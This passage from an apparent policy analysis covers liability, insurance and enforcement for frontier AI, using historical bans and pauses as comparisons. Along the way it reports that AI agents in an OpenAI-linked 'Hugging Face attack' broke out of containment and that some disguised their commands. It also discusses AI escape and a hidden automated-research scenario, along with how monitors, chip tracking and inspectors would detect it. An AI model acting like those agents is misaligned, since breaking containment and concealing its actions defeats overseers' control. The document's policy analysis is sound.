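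Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that two possible "liability gaps" came up in the consultation. One is the difficulty of proving causation, which he considers more theoretical than real. The other is harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. British strict liability for products generally covers AI only when it is inside a physical product, such as a self-driving car. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this limit.

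In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make AI claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

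A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, and helps claimants who face technically complex evidence. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. Neither directive would enable a bankrupt developer to pay.

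### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the expected cost of a catastrophe while they still can. A court would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after a smaller accident that could have become much worse.

Suppose that poor containment has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in that does $50 million of damage and a 0.01% chance of leading to a $5 trillion catastrophe. A developer worth $300 billion could not pay the last $4.7 trillion. The expected harm that it escapes paying for is:

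0.0001 × $4.7 trillion = $470 million

The court can collect this only when a break-in occurs, which is 1% of the time. The punitive award must therefore be a hundred times larger:

$470 million ÷ 0.01 = $47 billion

The developer could pay that, and that prospect would restore the missing incentive. But the award is 940 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Congress could write Weil's formula into a statute, which would at least give developers fair warning, but developers would challenge it.

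The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The right award would be $4.7 billion if the chance of catastrophe were ten times lower, and $470 billion, which would bankrupt the company, if it were ten times higher. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that his remedies are much more controversial than his account of existing law, though he attributes the controversy mostly to doubts about catastrophic risk or political feasibility.

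In a comment on the essay, Weil also acknowledged that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore award punitive damages only if the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A chatbot's false statement about a business probably wouldn't qualify, but the Hugging Face attack probably would, because better containment would help against both a minor break-in and a major escape.

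This condition is sensible, but companies would still be tempted to hide accidents. A company facing a $47 billion bill might be less forthcoming than OpenAI was, so the proposal would need strong reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. It would also do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement would replace a distant threat of bankruptcy with a yearly premium. A developer that reduced its risk would pay less, provided the insurer could tell. Shavell found that compulsory full cover leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe what they do. If insurers can't, companies take no care at all, because they pay the same premium however they behave and the insurer pays for the accident.

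Insurers often test an AI model before covering it, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But they would also need to see unreleased models and developers' internal security, and they have few past losses on which to base premiums.

The larger obstacle is the amount of money available.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $5 trillion loss |
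|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | Up to $50 million | 0.001% |
| Trout's estimate of the most commercial cover one company can buy | $20 billion | 0.4% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | 22% |

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

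Insurers are especially afraid of many claims at once. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of such claims on the same day. Many insurers are preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

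Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. He would encourage developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. A single insurer would also have no competitors to undercut by ignoring risks. Trout would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. This looks more promising than a general insurance requirement, though a mutual with about five members might find it awkward to refuse to cover one of them.

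Weil would have the required amount of insurance cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). A law that required cover nobody sold would amount to a ban until insurers chose to offer it. If the law required only what insurers now sell, nearly all of a $5 trillion loss would be uncovered, and the main benefit would be the inspections.

### A cap on liability and a public backstop

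Some industry officials want the US government to cover the losses that private insurers won't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private companies pay for the first layers of losses from a catastrophe and the government pay for the rest, as in the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Insurers would know the most they could lose, so they might offer more cover, and victims would have a better chance of compensation.

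But a cap on its own would weaken deterrence. If the developer in the earlier example could never owe more than $20 billion, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $20 million to it instead of $300 million. The developer would be less careful, and taxpayers would bear the extra risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) offers a better version, in which the government charges a premium based on each developer's risk. It points out that governments already bear such risks, because none can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. With a yearly risk of 0.01% and a $20 billion cap, the expected loss above the cap would be:

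0.0001 × $4.98 trillion = $498 million

A developer that halved its risk would save about $249 million a year in premiums. Unlike damages, it would pay the premium before any disaster, so the premium could deter even a harm that left nobody to sue, and would not depend on a warning accident.

The premium would be hard to set because the developer knows far more about its models than a government agency does. Companies would also lobby for lower rates, and no single rate would look obviously wrong. But an imperfect premium would be better than a free guarantee, which would subsidize risk-taking.

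### Making executives pay

Making executives pay damages would add little money. An executive with $10 billion could pay 0.2% of a $5 trillion loss, and directors' insurance might cover some of that. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover if employees had reported a safety problem internally. Executives would then have a personal reason to take such reports seriously, but also to discourage employees from writing them.

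The threat of prison does not depend on how much a person owns. Shavell included criminal liability among his remedies because people who would risk their assets may still fear prison, though he noted that punishment is costly for society. The American and British bills to ban superintelligence both rely on criminal liability. After a catastrophe there might be no prosecutor or claimant left, so the crime has to be something an executive does beforehand. Hiding a break-in or lying to a safety inspector would be good candidates, because a prosecutor could prove either without estimating the probability of a disaster.

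## What happened with earlier bans, pauses and safety duties?

Governments and scientists have used bans, pauses, safety duties and compulsory insurance on other dangerous activities, and AI campaigners cite the results. The 2023 pause letter, for example, listed human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous among the activities society had managed to stop. The full record is more mixed, and success depended a great deal on how many people wanted to continue the activity and how easily others could detect them.

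### A weapons ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that binds governments and has no end date. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts that countries outside the two Cold War blocs had pressed for strict verification, but the final text contained none. According to the analyst Glenn Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections on its territory. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

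The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the expansion decision to between 1969 and 1971, around the time President Richard Nixon was closing the American program. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs better suited to war. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

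The United States and Britain protested formally in May 1990. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat official who delivered the draft of the Soviet reply, later called it "a lie from beginning to end", according to slides from CISSM (2019), a University of Maryland research center. The full extent of the program emerged only in the 1990s, after defections (Chas, 2022). President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Zilinskas reports that Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

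The largest biological weapons program in history ran for about twenty years under a treaty that prohibited it. The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to judge. Most appear to have complied, but nobody can be sure without inspections, and the United States had renounced its weapons before the treaty existed. In August 2026 a working group was still negotiating how to strengthen the treaty, according to CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026).

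Sanders and Casar compare their bill's prison terms with those for nuclear weapons, but germ weapons are in some ways a closer parallel to AI because the same equipment can serve harmless and forbidden purposes. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or anthrax, and a chip can run a homework tutor or help train a dangerous model. Frontier training is easier to detect than a germ laboratory because it needs huge data centers. But countries gave up little when they renounced germ weapons, since no industry depended on them and the superpowers already had nuclear weapons. An AI ban would ask governments to forgo large profits and perhaps a military advantage, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger.

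### The ban on cloning babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person.

A 1990 British law that required a license to create or use human embryos was thought to ban human cloning. But it defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilization. In November 2001 the High Court accepted a campaign group's argument that cloned embryos fell outside the law. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act less than three weeks later. Higher courts eventually reversed the ruling, but the episode shows that a careful definition can miss a technology its drafters did not foresee, and that a legislature can repair such a gap quickly if almost everyone agrees.

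Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilization. The ban covered a single physical act, so doctors knew exactly what they could not do. Researchers could still clone embryos for medical research under license. In the US, the House voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, but the Senate never passed a ban because its members disagreed about whether to allow cloning for research. Some states have their own bans.

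Nobody has verifiably cloned a human baby, even in places without a ban, so laws are probably only part of the reason. Dolly the sheep was the one success from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. Trying this on people would risk miscarriages and severe disabilities, and infertile couples have better options. Even a strong consensus doesn't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Most of his profession opposed the experiment and learned about it only after the birth.

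Frontier AI differs from cloning in nearly every respect. Developers have customers, investors and a working product, and many of their scientists think the work should continue. The feature of the cloning ban most worth copying is that the 2001 act forbade one identifiable step. A law against starting a large training run without permission would do the same.

### The scientists' halt of 1974

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists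 in open research followed it.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, but the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound laboratories it funded, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than many had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

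Compared with the AI proposals, this pause was well designed. It covered only named experiments, and its organizers planned from the start to hold a meeting to decide what came next. The scientists could also make the work safer by using bacteria so weakened that they were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to contain a capable model, so an AI conference held seven months into a pause might end without a safe way to resume.

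The organizers had an easier task in other ways too. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and hardly anyone was making a profit. Genentech, the company that developed the bacterial insulin, was not founded until 1976. Scientists did not fully agree about the danger, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that the fears were exaggerated. But waiting a few months did them little harm. The AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 raised the alarm about their own work, as Berg's group had, but their employers have far more to lose from a delay.

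The halt also influenced only people who cared what their colleagues thought. A letter in a scientific journal would not have changed the minds of Soviet leaders, who had by then decided to build a weapons program around genetic engineering.

### The virus research pause of 2014

The US government announced a narrower pause on October 17, 2014, covering research reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Such work is a type of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Experiments with bird flu in 2011 had already caused a dispute, but a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories directly prompted the pause, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

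The pause covered only government-funded work, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. The government released no new money for the covered experiments. According to ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, the government stopped work under existing contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

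The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017, when the health department adopted a process for weighing each project's risks and benefits before funding it. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the department's own count, lists only four projects reviewed under this process. Reviewers accepted two, with changes, and rejected the parts of the other two that involved enhanced viruses.

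Four is a small number, perhaps because few scientists proposed such experiments or because the definition missed too many of them. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over one NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses, which involved scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics think both the pause and the later review should have covered the study, but NIH reportedly concluded that it met the criteria for neither. An agency that funds research and also decides whether a rule applies to that research has a conflict of interest, much like an AI developer that classifies its own models.

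The rules have kept changing since. A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. They missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the new policy almost 15 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. Scientists who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation.

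Scientists still disagree about gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* in Healthcare Purchasing News.

In this case, as with frontier AI, experts disagreed about whether the work was worth its risks. Officials also had to define the danger by what an experiment might produce, as S. 5493 does with its precursor traits. But the government could find all 18 projects in its own accounts and stop paying for them. It can't do that to frontier developers, which raise their money from investors and customers. An AI pause would need a statute, and the businesses it stopped would have much more money for lobbying than the virologists had.

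### Britain's duty to protect workers

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a long-running example of a broad duty of care. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else their work puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaking the duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt.

The wording is stricter than it sounds. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for Health and Safety Executive inspectors, takes the test from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

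If $200 million of extra testing would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, a developer could skip the tests under Learned Hand's test because they cost more than they save. Under the British test, the developer would have to show that a cost of twice the benefit was grossly disproportionate. It would probably fail, because HSE requires a larger disproportion to justify skipping a precaution when the danger is greater.

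The act also requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If this British rule applied to AI, developers would probably lose cases in which nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, because they would bear the burden of proof.

Enforcement is selective. HSE brought 250 prosecutions in a recent 12-month period, won 88% of them and secured £34.5 million in fines, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). Inspectors can also act before an accident, and in 2024-25 they issued about 1,200 notices prohibiting dangerous work. But RoSPA, a British safety charity, cites an estimate that the average workplace gets a visit only once every 14 years, so most employers have to apply the duty without an inspector's help.

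Deaths at work have fallen greatly since 1974. Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, gives an official figure of 651 for that year. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 126 in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers, down from about 2.9 in 1974.

Part of the fall happened because millions of people moved from mines and factories to offices and shops, so the act can't be credited with all of it. *Reflections on Robens* (Spence, 2022), by a former chief statistician at HSE, draws on a study of non-fatal injuries between 1986 and 2003. The injury rate fell by about a third, and changes in the jobs people did would have cut it by about 20% even if each job had stayed as dangerous as before, which accounts for some 60% of the improvement. Spence gives no equivalent figure for deaths.

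Deaths were also falling before 1974. Spence found that they fell by 3.5% a year in the 1960s, and that the death rate fell by 4.8% a year from 1974 to 2019-20. If the slower pace had continued for those 45 years, what remained of the 1974 rate would have been:

0.965^45 ≈ 0.20

So the rate would have fallen by 80% anyway, compared with an actual fall of 88%. The early data are poor, and progress might have slowed without the act, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The rate also fell in other countries under different laws, by 84% in France and Poland and by 81% in Spain, over slightly different periods. Spence concludes, plausibly, that the act deserves part of the credit, especially for the fall in non-fatal injuries, where Britain improved faster than most comparable countries.

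The death figures also leave out harm that takes decades to appear. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work still causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number killed in accidents.

For catastrophic AI risk, the bigger limitation is that these statistics mostly describe common accidents. Falls and vehicle collisions happen often enough for employers to learn what careful work looks like, but they have few rare disasters to learn from. In 1988, 14 years after the act became law, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then made offshore operators write a detailed "safety case" and get HSE to accept it before they could operate. The general duty still applied, but Britain no longer relied on it alone for the most dangerous installations. Frontier AI is more like an oil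 platform than an ordinary workplace, since there are few operators and one failure could be disastrous. But engineers understood gas explosions much better than anyone understands how an AI system might escape control.

### Shared insurance for nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. Investors feared these plants because one accident could bankrupt the owner. The act caps what the industry must pay and makes sure some money is available for victims. After a serious accident, companies must give up many of their legal defenses, so victims would not usually have to prove carelessness.

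The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion. If damages exceeded that total, Congress would decide whether to provide more. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year toward the shared excess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

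The scheme has never faced a major test, and no American accident has used up its first layer of insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

That record is encouraging but proves less than it seems to. American reactors have operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total. When something has not happened in n trials, statisticians often treat 3/n as the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

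3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006 per reactor per year

0.0006 × 94 operating reactors ≈ 0.056 per year

The claims record alone therefore can't rule out a yearly chance of about 1 in 18 that claims from an accident exceed the first layer. Engineers have other reasons to think the true figure is much lower. Claims from a severe accident could also exceed the American scheme's total coverage. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would cost about $70 billion, more than four times that total.

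The shared layer gives each owner a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After Three Mile Island the industry created its own inspection body, though probably also because it feared stricter regulation and public opposition. This supports Trout's proposal for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, but the coverage would have to be much larger. Five developers could raise the same $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, but the full $16 billion would cover only 0.3% of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

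Nuclear plants are also easier to supervise than AI because they are large and stay in one place. The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for companies that, unlike American AI developers, also need a federal license and work under government inspectors. Nuclear power needed help to attract investors in 1957, whereas frontier AI does not need it today.

### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Could outsiders see the activity? | Who had to comply | Money at stake | Did scientists agree? |
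|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Governments | Little commercial value | Mostly, about the danger |
| Reproductive cloning | Not until a birth | A few clinics and laboratories | Little | Nearly all opposed it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974-75 | Yes, through published research | A small research field | Little at the time | Most accepted the halt, but some doubted the danger |
| Virus research, 2014-17 | Yes, to the agency that paid for it | 18 projects | Research grants | No |
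| Workplace safety | Accidents yes, slow diseases often not | Almost every employer | Costs across the whole economy | Mostly |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Owners of 95 reactors | Billions of dollars | Broadly on how accidents happen, less on how likely they are |
| Frontier AI | Data centers yes, internal use often not | About five leading developers | Companies worth up to $1 trillion or more | No |

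No earlier case combines all the difficulties of frontier AI. The two halts on research come closest in subject, since both were meant to slow a science before it caused a disaster, but they involved little money. Nuclear power involved a lot of money, but governments controlled it from the start.

These cases are also a poor sample because they are well known. A secret violation enters the record only if someone exposes it. If nobody had defected from Biopreparat, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like a success, and other violations may still be hidden. The bans that seem to have worked are also a biased sample, because legislators find it easiest to ban what few people want to do. The clean record on cloning may therefore reflect a lack of demand more than the effect of the law.

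The choice of examples affects the impression they leave. A supporter of an AI ban could add the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all production of ozone-destroying chemicals, even though companies profited from them. An opponent could reply that those companies had substitutes to sell, and could add America's prohibition of alcohol, which Congress and the states abandoned after 13 years of widespread lawbreaking.

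Even a fair sample would not settle whether the laws caused the outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened without each law. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Scientists voluntarily stopped promising research in 1974, which disproves the claim that researchers never hold back. The Soviet program shows that a government can sign a ban and violate it for two decades. Legislators cannot use either example to estimate how likely an AI company or a rival country would be to comply.

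## Could each kind of law be enforced, at home and abroad?

Whether companies and countries obey a law depends partly on how likely they are to get caught. In a hypothetical case, an American developer finishes training a model but does not release it. Within two months, thousands of copies of the model are choosing and running experiments and drawing conclusions for the company's next model. The human researchers approve a weekly summary. About fifty employees know how little of the research people still do, and the company tells nobody outside.

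This would be hard for a regulator to notice because nobody is hurt, customers see no new product, and the company's data centers look as busy as before.

### One secret under five laws

The developer would clearly break the ban in S. 5493, the Sanders-Casar bill, which covers internal use of any model that can automate AI research. The company's own records would probably prove the violation. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could then order the company to disconnect or disable the model within days, although a criminal trial would take years. But the department would first have to learn about the model, and a company that could lose its right to operate has a strong reason to hide it.

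Whether a pause would cover the case depends on which activity it stops. S. 4214 would not cover it, because the developer is using existing data centers. A pause on large training runs would stop the company from training its next model but not from designing it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would forbid this use of a new model, but only for 60 to 90 days. To enforce it, an inspector would have to establish which model had done the work.

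Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission only to release a model. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test the model before the developer used it internally. They could find a problem early, and the commerce secretary could block the model.

SB 53, California's disclosure law, requires summaries of internal risks, but this developer could describe its system in them as a coding assistant. The attorney general would then have to prove that the company had made a materially misleading statement or broken its own safety framework, and could seek a fine but not a halt to the project. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go further. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the commerce secretary's emergency orders could cover models in internal use, and WLRN reports that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying.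 But the secretary would need evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, which a well-run secret project might not provide.

A duty of care would be the slowest to take effect. Nobody could claim damages before someone was hurt. An attorney general with the right to sue before harm occurs could ask a judge for an emergency order, but would first need some evidence. The developer could also reply that its competitors were automating their research.

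| Law | Who would probably find out | What they would have to prove | What they could order | Likely time from discovery to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (S. 5493) | Federal monitors or an employee | The model can automate research | Disconnecting or disabling the model | Days |
| Pause (Amodei's waiting period) | An inspector or an employee | A new model worked on its successor too soon | Not specified | Unknown |
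| Approval (SAFE AI Act) | Evaluators inside the company | The model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | A block on internal use | Days |
| Disclosure (SB 53) | An employee | A misleading statement or a broken promise | A fine | Months or years |
| Duty of care | An employee, or investigators after an accident | Unreasonable risk | An injunction or damages | Days in an emergency, otherwise years |

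### What chips and data centers reveal

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a more ambitious system, in which the owners of AI chips would report how much computing they do to a national agency and later to an international one. Eventually the hardware would send the reports automatically.

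Such reports would catch large training runs. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations lasting 90 days would need:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

A company can't easily hide 32,000 chips running one job for three months. Automated research is much easier to hide. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token:

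10,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^17 operations per second

1,000 chips would be enough even if each reached only a tenth of its top speed. A gigawatt data center can power several hundred thousand. The agents' experiments would need many more chips, but the experiments people ran before did too, so an electricity meter can't be used to tell which kind is running.

Chip tracking shows where the hardware is. A registry can list each chip's serial number and owner, and a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and a smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so if the server gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers.

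Without such checks, a manufacturer's count can quickly go out of date. Hashim and colleagues report that senators questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, in December about suspected diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Sen. Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed.

Tracking is therefore useful against smuggling and secret data centers, but it would not help in the invented case, because the developer's chips are all where they should be.

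### Inspectors and insiders

Someone has to look at the work itself to detect the automated research. An inspector based at the company could check which accounts start training runs, who chooses the experiments and how long people spend reviewing each plan. If one employee approved 300 plans in an afternoon, the approvals would be little evidence of human review.

In the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers took six days to reconstruct much of what more than 1,200 agents had done, which suggests that outside investigations can be quick. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI was cooperating. A less cooperative company could keep inspectors away from the relevant team, and some of OpenAI's agents had disguised their commands. The law should therefore require developers to send activity logs to storage that neither their employees nor their AI systems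 can alter.

Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a crime, for example by showing that the inspection follows a neutral plan. Congress could write a similar procedure for AI companies, or make access a condition of a license.

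In a country with no inspectors, evidence of a violation is most likely to come from whistleblowers. But SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice that AI was running the research might not be protected. A broader law would protect any employee or contractor.

It could also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade someone with millions of dollars in company stock to report a violation.

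Automation makes whistleblowers a weaker source of information. When a thousand people do the research, many know what is happening and any of them can report it. In the invented case only about fifty know, and a company that automates further will need fewer people. Legislators who want to rely on whistleblowers therefore have more reason to act early than those who plan to rely on inspectors.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. They cited several whistleblower accounts from the summer and asked Congress for mandatory independent audits. They are right that voluntary transparency is a poor way to detect a company that is hiding something.

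### Staff for a regulator

A regulator would need engineers who have trained large models and can recognize when people have stopped directing the research. It would also need security specialists to detect altered logs and protect the secrets that inspectors learn, investigators to interview employees, and lawyers to turn the findings into orders that courts would uphold.

The US government has far too few of these specialists. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including equipment, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25. Assigning five to each of five leading developers would leave nobody to write standards.

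FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. That could pay for 250 specialists, which seems adequate for five companies. Writing CAISI into law, as the draft proposed, would also stop a future administration from closing it without asking Congress.

Even a well-funded regulator would have trouble hiring inspectors, because most people with the right experience work for the companies, which pay more. Inspectors who hope to return to those companies may also be lenient. Barring inspectors from jobs at inspected companies for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also make hiring harder.

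Writing the rules takes time too. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report four years after Congress passed it. A new AI agency could start with simpler tasks. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes one in the July FRONTIER Act, which would set up a public register of large developers and require them to tell the Commerce Department who owns them.

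### Objections in American courts

Developers would probably argue that code is speech, so a law against building or sharing a model violates the First Amendment. They would be partly right. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what the code did, as opposed to what it expressed.

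The second approach suits most frontier AI laws. An order to stop a model from running experiments inside a company restricts an activity, and people don't read model weights for the ideas in them. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A law that stopped scientists from publishing better training methods would face the same objection, and the government would have less evidence of danger.

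Disclosure laws raise their own free-speech problem because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 is easier to defend because most of the disclosures it requires concern tests, security and incidents. But a company could object that a forecast of catastrophic risk is a disputed opinion rather than a fact.

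Congress also has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court has usually applied this requirement leniently. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law that let a federal agency set fees to pay for phone and internet access. It also accepted a private company's role in calculating the fees, because the agency had the final say. The ruling helps bills that use private evaluators. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration in July considered a watchdog modeled on the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The ruling would help that watchdog too.

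The Court is stricter when an agency claims a large power that Congress did not clearly grant. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected a plan to move power generation away from coal because the agency relied on vague language in an old statute. A president who tried to pause frontier AI under a general commerce law could lose for the same reason. The SAFE AI Act is less vulnerable to this challenge because it expressly mentions limits on capability growth. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so Congress should state plainly whether a rule covers internal use.

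### Who may regulate, Washington or the states?

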